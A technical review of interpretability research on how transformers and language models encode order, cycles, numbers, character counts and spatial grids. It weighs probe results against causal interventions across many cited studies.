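If the argument about resources is right, a network trained repeatedly on the same order should learn to store ranks, and one trained on many different orders should learn to chain premises together. Russin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on 100 orders of the same items, with the m-th order appearing in proportion to 1/mᵅ. When α is 0, every order makes up 1 per cent of the training data. When α is 10, the most common order makes up about 99.9 per cent.

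As α increased, the networks got better at answering from memory and worse at using premises about new items. They did well on both tests when α was between 2 and 4, where the most common order made up between 61 and 92 per cent of the training. The other 99 orders still mattered. In a related experiment, networks that saw one order on every trial never learned to follow premises that reversed it, even when nearly all their training included written reasoning.

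Conflict between orders was the main limit on the stored ranks. Russin and colleagues took networks that could already reason through premises and trained them on up to ten further orders. Accuracy from memory fell only gradually as orders were added if each order had its own items, but much more steeply if the orders rearranged the same seven items, because each item then needed a different rank in every order.

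## Lines, circles and grids in language models

Networks trained on rankings can store ranks along a direction, but language models learn about order and layout mostly from ordinary text. Researchers have found rough maps of the world inside these models, as well as loops for months and spirals for numbers. Probes can detect these shapes, but only some studies intervene in the model's computation to show that its later layers use them.

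### Maps and timelines

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 language models to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. For names the probes had not been trained on, they explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variance in coordinates and 79 to 84 per cent in year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned about the real world and not just "superficial statistics".

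Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words. The probes still explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent in year of death. Eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising", and western places have vectors close to those of the names of American universities, so a probe can estimate longitude from vocabulary. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, raised the figures to about 80 per cent.

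Llama-2 was still more precise about places. Half its predictions fell within about 760 km of the right location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. But most of the accuracy came from getting the country right. Always guessing the average position of places in the correct country would explain 96 per cent of the variance. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

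Barenholtz also trained probes with one continent left out at a time. If the activations formed a flat map with a single scale, a probe trained on the other continents could place towns on the missing one. For every continent, the predictions were worse than guessing the average position. This is evidence against a flat map but not against a curved one, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved surface is inaccurate on other parts.

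Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack maps, and the comparison doesn't show what the models do with the information. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered chronological and spatial order from models' output vectors without training a probe, but this also shows only that the order can be decoded, not that the models use it.

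### Why months form a loop

The twelve months can't be placed on a line so that each has its own point and is one step from the next, including December and January. Going round the year takes twelve steps and ends where it began, so six steps must go right and six must go left, which makes some months share a point. If January is at 0 and July is at 6, December ends up at 1 with February. Keeping the months in order at separate points, one step apart, breaks the cycle and leaves December eleven steps from January.

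A circle avoids both problems. With the months spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.52 apart, opposite months are 2 apart, and distance grows with the number of months between them. A cycle therefore needs at least two dimensions.

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. In 2025, Alexander Modell and colleagues found similar loops for colours and dates of the year. They proposed that the cosine similarity of two vectors reflects how close the things they represent are. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

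Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from the way words occur together:

1. Training static word embeddings gives words i and j vectors whose dot product is approximately log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]. Here P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears at all. The result is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would suggest.
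2. For two months, this association depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August.
3. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the pattern of associations unchanged. For any pattern with this symmetry, the principal components are waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on.
4. Each wave below the fastest has a sine and a cosine version of equal strength, and together they trace a circle. Because the association falls off smoothly with distance, the once-a-year wave is the strongest. The faster waves add ripples.

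For example, suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. After we subtract the part that all four vectors share, spring is at (0.67, 0, 0.27), summer at (0, 0.67, −0.27), autumn at (−0.67, 0, 0.27) and winter at (0, −0.67, −0.27). The first two coordinates put the seasons around a circle in the right order. The third alternates in sign, which bends the loop into a saddle shape.

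Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. For places, it gives a curved sheet whose strongest components vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can estimate a year or a latitude by adding up a few of these components, and it becomes more accurate as it includes more. This would explain why probes for place and time work even on static embeddings.

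The loop does not depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues removed all associations between months from their data, and the embeddings still placed the months in a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so a month's associations with them are enough to locate it in the year. Associations with words that have no season, such as "one" to "seventeen", could not order the months in this way.

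*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. For example, moving every note of a chord up or down by the same amount turns it into another chord. This symmetry implies that learned vectors for chords will contain the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory.

These proofs apply to word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. Karkada and colleagues find similar shapes in language models, where a word's vector also depends on its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the vectors for the months come closer to forming a circle from layer to layer.

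The statistical account explains why a loop forms, but not whether the model uses it. To find the month five months after November, a model could rotate the vector for November by five twelfths of a circle, or 150 degrees, and arrive at April. Karkada and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues as evidence that models use circular structure to answer such questions. They also cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, which reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A model that works this way might add 11 and 5 to get 16 and then convert 16 to April. The months would still form a loop, but the model would not use it for the arithmetic.

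### Adding with a helix

The evidence of use is stronger for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of these terms:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

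The first term places the number on a line. The others place it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the line combined with all four circles a generalised helix.

On the circle with period 10, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point, so a reader can find the last digit from a number's position. The circle with period 100 has a different point for every number from 0 to 99, but the points are close together. If both circles have a radius of 1, neighbouring points are 0.06 apart on the circle with period 100 and 0.62 apart on the circle with period 10. The helix records remainders, as a residue code does, but its other three periods all divide 100, so their circles add precision but do not extend the range.

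Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 15 is at 180. The total is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 54 degrees, which add up to 151.2, the position of 42.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

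1. The vectors at the tokens for 27 and 15 each contain the helix for that number.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in layers 14 to 18 turn these into the helix for 42. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes the vector at each token separately.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few attention heads, read this helix and raise the score of the token "42".

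Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching it into sums. In 63 + 15, for example, they would replace the vector at "63" with the fitted helix for 27 and measure how much this raised the score of 42. At the best layer, the real vector for 27 raised the score by 8.3 on average, and the helix, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.2. A fit with nine powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on) raised it by only 3.1. The circles without the line raised it by 6.8, so the line contributes little. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, and removing the helix's directions from the vectors did about as much damage as removing the whole vectors.

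This makes the helix deployable for addition, meaning that it plays a causal part in the model's answers. It is less clear how the model combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

but they couldn't isolate this step. The identity involves multiplying coordinates, which a weighted sum can't do. By contrast, a weighted sum is all it takes to add two positions on a line, as Shea's circuit of three neurons does with firing rates. Kantamneni and Tegmark have preliminary evidence that GPT-J's line is too noisy for accurate sums. A small error on the line could turn 42 into 45, while the circle with period 10 keeps these answers well apart.

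The helix explains only part of what the models do with numbers. It was less effective than an equally large set of principal components on three of five other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the detailed steps only in GPT-J, which gets about 80 per cent of these sums right. Llama3.1-8B gets 98 per cent right, but patching in the helix for the answer had less effect than in GPT-J, so Llama3.1-8B may partly rely on another method.

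### Counting characters to the end of a line

Some documents, such as old emails, start a new line whenever the next word would push the line past a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where the lines end, although it receives tokens and can't see the page. In one example from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

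Gurnee and colleagues examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. After the model's second layer, a linear probe could predict this number, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variance. The average vectors for the counts form a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than a straight line. They also found ten directions in the activations that each respond to a range of counts. For example, one responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to roughly 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and get wider for larger counts, much like the tuning curves of neurons that respond to number.

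Representing the counts along a straight line would have two disadvantages. First, if 150 counts were spaced evenly along a line from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, but the model rescales vectors before each layer reads them, which would remove much of the difference. Second, an attention head's score is the dot product of two transformed vectors, so if the count and the line width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product. It would keep growing as the count increased, without a peak to mark the approaching end of the line of text.

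Two dimensions are enough to solve the second problem. Suppose character counts and line widths are both arranged around circles, with two degrees per character. An attention head could rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees before comparing them with the widths. A count of 45 would then point the same way as a width of 50, and a count of 75 the same way as a width of 80. The dot product would be highest when exactly five characters remained, whatever the line width.

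Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this with the curves in Claude. The token that starts a new line carries the width of the previous line, and the heads compare this width with the character count at the current token. Before the heads transform them, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one of the heads, the similarity reaches nearly 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly smaller than the width. A single head can't distinguish every possible number of characters left in the line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

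The model must then compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. In late layers, the vectors for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, it ranked a random case that needed a new line above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time. Part of the error comes from the model's guesses about the next word.

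Interventions show that the model uses both the count and the estimate of remaining space. Removing the directions that carry the count made predictions much worse only where a new line was the right answer. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" example, in only six dimensions, changed whether the model started a new line. Changing the estimate of remaining space had the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues produced a kind of optical illusion in a language model. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a point where the character count restarts. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary text without changing the length of the line, attention heads that normally attend to the last new line also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

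In Shea's terms, this is a better candidate for a structural representation than the addition helix, because the relation between the count vector and the width vector stands for the space left on the line, and specific attention heads respond to that relation. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

### How far the counting result extends

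Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three smaller models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They used four tasks: bracket nesting depth, the indentation of Python code, a token's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. They averaged the activation vectors for each value, then examined how many principal components were needed to describe these averages.

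| Property | Best probe result on new examples | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | usually 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 54–69% of variance explained | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a property forms a clean one-dimensional shape if the current token is enough to determine its value. Properties that depend on several tokens, or on the meaning of the text, have more complicated shapes.

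Bassi and Tomar's own results for brackets cast doubt on this. The two brackets in "((" are the same character at different depths, so the token alone can't determine the depth. The probes got at least 99 per cent of the training examples right but only slightly more than half of the new ones. In the one model for which they show the similarities at a single layer, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 is far from them. One component would then account for most of the variance even if the other depths were in no order.

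Bassi and Tomar also measured how much attention heads "twist" each shape, by checking whether the distances between values change when a head transforms the vectors. Qwen3-4B had a maximum score of 0.80 for indentation, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 for the Gemma models, and the heads that twisted most kept the indentation levels in order. This score doesn't measure what Gurnee and colleagues found, because a head that only rotated a curve to line it up with another would leave the distances unchanged and score zero. The test also involves only one quantity at a time, whereas the heads in Claude compare two.

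To test how much the shapes matter, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value. This made probes much less accurate, while doing the same along random directions generally made little difference. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, the result shows that the information is concentrated in the three main directions, but not that the models use it to write text. The study looks for curves in new tasks, but it doesn't add evidence that models compute with them.

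### Digits, circles and lines

The tangled result for order of magnitude does not contradict the addition helix. Bassi and Tomar averaged over all numbers with the same order of magnitude, such as 10 to 99. Averaging over complete turns of a circle gives its centre, so the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would disappear from these averages even if every number had a place on them.

Models may also represent numbers one digit at a time, as Levy and Geva argued in a 2024 paper on digit representations in base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe that paper's model of numbers as a circle in base 10 and consider its causal evidence limited. How a model divides text into tokens can make separate digits hard to avoid. Llama3.1-8B has a single token for each number up to 999, but Gemma-2-9B splits 447 into three tokens and needs some way to combine them. If Feucht and colleagues are right about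 base-10 addition, decimal structure also matters for questions about months.

Unlike the helix, a code with a separate circle for each digit needs a carry step for addition. Adding 7 and 5 on a circle of ten gives 2, which doesn't show that the sum passed ten, so a later step has to carry 1 into the tens when adding 27 and 15. On the helix's circle with period 100, the angle changes a little with every unit, like the hour hand of a clock moving between hours. Adding the angles for 27 and 15 therefore gives 42 directly.

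Encoding each digit separately also changes which errors are likely. If noise changes one digit of 447, the result is as likely to be 547 as 448. When the number is encoded as a position on a line, a small amount of noise leads only to a nearby number.

| Format | Easy for a simple reader | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a straight line | Comparing sizes and adding rough values | Telling neighbours apart when there is noise |
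| Line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Reading the last digit, or whether a number is even | Adding angles, which requires products |
| Separate code for each digit | Reading exact digits and using the same sums in every place | Carrying, and comparing sizes across several digits |
| Curve through several dimensions | Telling neighbours apart and detecting a fixed gap between two quantities | Building the curve, which takes several attention heads |

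A model can use more than one of these formats for the same number. The helix combines the line and the circles. A task that needs only the number's rough size could rely on the line, while addition relies on the circles.

### The same arrangement in different directions

A number's vector also depends on what the surrounding sentence is about. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, sequences, and properties such as being even. They used two older models, BERT and GPT-2, along with Qwen2.5 and a version of it with extra training in mathematics.

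The numbers were arranged in much the same way in each task. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and scaled the arrangement for one task to fit that for another, and the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. In the mathematical model, however, the arrangements mostly lay in different directions. The main components for one task typically explained less than a fifth of the variance in another, except for closely related tasks such as finding the next and the previous number.

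A reader trained to find larger numbers in one kind of sentence might therefore fail in another, even though the order is explicit in both. It would first need to transform one set of vectors to match the other. Hu and colleagues found that linear transformations could do this for many pairs of tasks, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 after the transformation. Such correlations can be high by chance when there are few examples and many dimensions, so the comparison with shuffled numbers is better evidence. Neither analysis shows that the models carry out these transformations.

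Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found a similar pattern across different subjects. They compared 18 words and phrases for forms of water, such as "snow" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees. For each one, they averaged Gemma-2-2B's activations over texts that expressed the concept and subtracted the average over texts that didn't. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words.

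Cowley and colleagues then looked at the changes from colder to warmer within each set, such as from icy to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured how similar every change was to every other change in the same set, and checked whether the two sets ranked these similarities in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, it averaged 0.31 rather than zero, because two changes that share a starting point or endpoint tend to be similar whatever the labels are. 5 per cent of the shuffles gave a correlation above 0.41.

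Yet corresponding changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. The match is a partial second-order isomorphism with no common direction for "warmer", so adding the Celsius direction to the representation of "icy water" would not produce that of "boiling water".

The two larger models that Cowley and colleagues tested gave similar results. So did three pairs of subjects linked by common metaphors, such as war and argument, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The match between food and ideas was less secure, because at one layer it lost statistical significance when the researchers dropped a single pair of words. Only two of ten pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, matched better than chance, perhaps because the professions are so similar in other ways that their shared roles don't stand out.

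Cowley and colleagues suggest that models arrange related subjects in similar ways so that later layers can compare them with little computation, and that this might also explain why the curves bend through so many dimensions. The co-occurrence account offers a simpler explanation for temperature. If words for water and numerical temperatures each form an ordered series, and the words in each series appear together more often when they are close in temperature, the two series should form similar rippled curves. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, but comparing water words with an unrelated series, such as historical years, would help. The co-occurrence explanation is less convincing for war and argument, whose words have no obvious single order. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that any model uses the matches.

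In *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, Kobrosly (2026) intervened on the arrangement of vectors in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The experiment used 32 prompts, each containing a grid with YES and NO markers. Each prompt had two versions with different markers and different answers. While a model processed one version, Kobrosly moved the vectors at the markers so that their arrangement around their average matched the other version's. The model then tended to give the other version's answer. Moving only the average, or adding the same amount of noise, had almost no effect.

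This shows that the vectors at the markers affect the answer, but not that later layers use the relations between them. Restoring the arrangement also restores each marker's YES or NO value. Moving the average shifts every marker's vector by the same amount, so it can't swap a YES for a NO. A model that processed each marker separately could produce the same results.

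## What can be inferred from structure found, or not found, in a network

Researchers who find a line, circle or grid in a network's activations often conclude that the network represents the order or layout in question. The argument usually goes like this:

1. A probe or plot recovers the relation from the activations.
2. The activations already carried the relation, so the probe did not supply it.
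3. Later parts of the network use the relation when they produce an answer.
4. So the network represents the relation.

A study can establish the first claim without settling the next two. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the third claim for GPT-J's number helix, but Singh didn't test it for the lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### When the probe supplies the order

A linear probe can act as a lookup table, as it did in the network with one unit for each of four people. If a network has one unit for each number from 1 to 10, the probe fits the true order with the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a researcher shuffles the units' labels to 4, 9, 1 and so on, the probe learns those numbers as its weights and again makes no errors. Because it can fit any order equally well, its perfect score on the true one is no evidence that the activations are in order.

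Leaving a number out of training exposes the problem, as it did with Cleo's height. If the researcher leaves out 7, the probe predicts its constant for that number. When training keeps the weights as small as possible, this constant is the average of the other nine numbers, 5.33. The prediction is 6 when the missing number is 1, and 5 when it is 10. The ten held-out predictions therefore run in reverse order, with a correlation of −1 with the true numbers.

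| Activations for the ten numbers | Fit to true labels | Fit to shuffled labels | Prediction for a number left out (true labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per number | perfect | perfect | about 5 or 6, whatever the number |
| Evenly spaced on a line, nothing else | perfect | poor | exact |
| Evenly spaced on a line, with unrelated variation in many other dimensions | perfect | perfect | close, if the line stands out enough |

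The last row, the network with one unit per number, is the most realistic because a linear probe can fit any labels to almost any ten vectors with nine or more dimensions, and language models have thousands.

To test whether a probe has found the order of numbers, the researcher has to leave whole numbers out of its training data, not just some of the sentences that mention them. If the network has a separate unit for each number, a new sentence about 7 still activates the unit for 7, so a probe that works as a lookup table would pass the weaker test. Passing the stricter test shows only that a linear reader could use the order, which is what usable information measures, and not that any part of the network does use it.

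### Grids that a prompt creates

It is hard to test whether a model uses an order it learned in training, because its training text may also contain the answers. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a layout and conveying it only through the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk around the grid, always moving to a word directly above, below or beside the last one, and gave the resulting list to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model received no description of the grid and had to continue the list with a word next to the current one on the grid.

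After a long enough walk, the average vectors for the sixteen words formed a recognisable grid along the first two principal components. When the words were arranged in a ring, the vectors formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

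E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, and Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

They also considered whether the model was just copying. Their formula for copying assumes that the model succeeds once a word has appeared in the list. The chance of this after l words is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, where n is the number of different words. With 25 different words, the chance reaches 98 per cent after 100 words. The model's accuracy didn't follow this curve, or one that required two appearances, but rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out copying that becomes perfect after one or two appearances, but not copying that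 becomes more reliable as a pair of words recurs, which wouldn't follow either curve.

### A grid as a by-product

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes such a mechanism. An induction circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word that follows it. Induction heads then find where the current word appeared earlier and raise the score of whatever came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this prediction is always valid even though the circuit has no map.

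Ablating attention heads supports this account. The intact model gave valid words a total probability of about 0.90. This fell to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads (of 1,024 heads), to about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, and to about 0.85 without 32 random heads. Dividing the probability evenly among the sixteen words would give valid words about 0.2, so the circuit accounts for much of the performance but perhaps not all of it.

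Removing the induction heads left the grid visible, so a model can represent the grid and still do the task badly. Removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid. The proposed explanation is that these heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, and consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid.

Four words in a row show how mixing creates an order. Suppose their vectors start as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), each 1.41 from the others. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours, they become (1, 1, 0, 0), (½, 1, ½, 0), (0, ½, 1, ½) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first word is now 0.71 from the second, 1.58 from the third and 2 from the fourth. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* describes the same calculation with sixteen random vectors of 4,096 entries. After one round of mixing, a clear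 four-by-four grid appeared.

The calculation is much simpler than a language model. A real head transforms a vector before copying it, and previous-token heads work from the start of the list, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. Park and colleagues report preliminary evidence that changing the words' positions along the main components affects the model's predictions. But the induction heads may take the mixed vectors as input, so changing these vectors could disrupt copying even if the model doesn't use a map.

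Copying does not as easily explain the results from a harder version of the task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of sixteen places on a grid four words with similar meanings, such as four animals. Each visit to a place added one of its four words to the list at random. The researchers left out every step between certain pairs of words, yet the model Gemma-2-27B still favoured those steps when they came up later, though less strongly than steps it had seen. A circuit that copies only exact pairs can't do this, but one that treats words with similar meanings alike might, so this result doesn't establish that the model uses a map either.

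### Inert grids

If a model has built a map from the prompt, it should be able to use the map for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert if a probe can decode it but the model can't use it for the task, and flexibly deployable if the model can use it in contexts unlike the one that produced it.

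The researchers used four openly available models: three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B. They arranged words in lines of 16 or 25 and in grids of four by four or five by five. As the prompt grew longer, the distances between vectors generally came to match the number of steps between words, though in some cases the match later worsened.

In the first experiment, the models again had to name a valid next word. They did so reliably when the list began their own reply and the next word followed immediately, but they struggled when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from their reply. In the second version, the vectors matched the layout at least as well as in the first, and longer lists didn't improve the answers. Copying would explain the difference in performance, because an induction head continues from the current token, which after the formatting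 tokens is no longer a word from the grid.

In the second experiment, the models had to use the layout in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. All four models did poorly. On the four-by-four grid, their best accuracy was about 40 per cent, whether the rule was one step down or two.

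Even 40 per cent overstates what they could do. For the one-step rule, guessing among the words that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time. The two-step rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, and six served as examples. Those six pairs and the question together use thirteen of the sixteen words, so guessing among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

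Lepori and colleagues checked whether the models had failed to learn the rule from the examples. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75 per cent right on the four-by-four grid, so those models could learn the rule. In case the models hadn't connected the rule with the walk, another version of the prompt began with three complete examples of the task, but accuracy remained poor.

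This is good evidence that a layout can be easy to decode from activations and of little use to the model. However, "inert" may cover two different failures, because the model may fail to use a layout or may encode it poorly where it is needed. The grid was clear in the vectors for words in the walk, but less clear in the vectors for the same words in the examples of the rule, which the model was partly relying on when it needed the layout. Later heads could in principle have retrieved the layout from the walk. The models didn't do so successfully, but without an intervention the experiment can't show that the grid had no effect at all.

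### Reasoning models on the same task

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. All four date from 2025, so these results may not hold for newer models.

Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so the rule wasn't the obstacle for them either. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The researchers counted any such answer as correct, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule mapped one position to another improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

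Written reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when its reasoning was limited to 128 tokens, the lowest setting available, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning, especially when it had to name the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that the written steps can be faulty and that, without them, the model has to rely on its activations. This remains a guess because nobody outside Google can examine those activations.

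### Spatial information that later layers barely use

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked for a similar gap in ordinary spatial questions. The models had to combine statements such as "A is left of B", track which way someone was facing after a series of turns, or work out a final position after a series of moves. Linear probes on the middle layers did moderately well, explaining up to 38 per cent of the variance in relative positions and up to 46 per cent in final coordinates. They did much worse on the last layers.

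An and colleagues conclude that the models build spatial representations but make only weak use of them in their answers. The decline in the last layers is poor support for this, because a model no longer needs the coordinates once it has computed its answer. Their patching experiment fits this explanation. Replacing middle-layer activations with those for a different position shifted the model's answers towards that position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18, but the same change in the last layers had little effect.

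The study also found that probes recovered positions from Llama-3-8B about as well as from Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama answered at most 4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing would score far higher, so Llama probably failed to give its answers in the required form, and its low score may have nothing to do with space.

The results for facing direction are also hard to interpret. No linear probe could recover the direction, yet removing a few internal features linked to it reduced accuracy by 29 per cent. The drop can't be 29 percentage points, because no model got more than 28 per cent of these questions right. If the drop is relative, accuracy fell from 28 to about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions. The removal might have destroyed information about direction that a linear probe can't read, or disrupted something else the model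 needs to answer.

### Relations that go missing between words and sentences

A relation can also be present in one vector and nearly absent from the vector that a later process reads. Garg and Shani (*When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, 2026) studied vision-language models, which relate text to images. Their main example was CLIP, which turns a caption into a single vector and compares it with a vector for the image. They changed one word in each caption, either a colour ("red" to "blue") or a relation ("on" to "beneath"), and tested whether a probe trained on the original captions would detect the new word.

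The scores in the table are the probe's accuracy minus chance accuracy. The comparison with word counts uses only how often each word appears, not word order.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's single vector for the caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP's vectors at the changed word | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Highest possible score | 0.917 | 0.938 |

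CLIP's caption vector preserves most of the information about colour in the words, but less than a fifth of the information about spatial relations. The relation can be decoded almost perfectly at the word that expresses it, so the loss happens when CLIP combines the words into one vector. With a single sentence, the score for relations rose to 0.487, about half of what word counts achieve, so part of the loss comes from compressing up to five sentences at once.

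A network can register the word "on" without encoding which object is on which. "Cat on mat" and "mat on cat" contain the same words, and a probe on CLIP's caption vectors told original captions from swapped ones only 57 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Part of that margin may come from plausibility, since a cup on a table is more common than a table on a cup.

Garg and Shani studied only the part of each model that processes text, and their scores don't predict behaviour closely. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had the lowest spatial score of the models they tested but chose the correct caption over one with the wrong relation slightly more often than CLIP (70.6 against 69.3 per cent). Both models choose by comparing single vectors, so the vectors must preserve some difference that helps them choose, even though the probe detects little of it.

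### Geometry that accompanies success

Some structures appear mainly when a model succeeds. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with a correct response of "left" or "right". Occasionally, all four correct responses reversed without warning. After a reversal, a learner who has grasped the structure of the task can switch the other three responses after one mistake, while one who memorised each word separately has to relearn all four.

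In some sessions the models switched after one mistake, reaching about 80 per cent accuracy on the next trial, compared with more than 90 per cent for people. In those sessions, the difference between the two sets of rules tended to lie in the same direction in activation space across trial conditions. A decoder trained to distinguish the two sets in some conditions could therefore distinguish them in others.

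This correlation can't show which came first, so Zeng and Wang also trained models with an added penalty that pushed the higher layers towards this geometry. The share of sessions in which models switched after one mistake rose to 2.7 times its previous level. This is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry helps, but the penalty may also have improved something else. Moving activations along the rule direction without changing the model's weights would be a more specific test.

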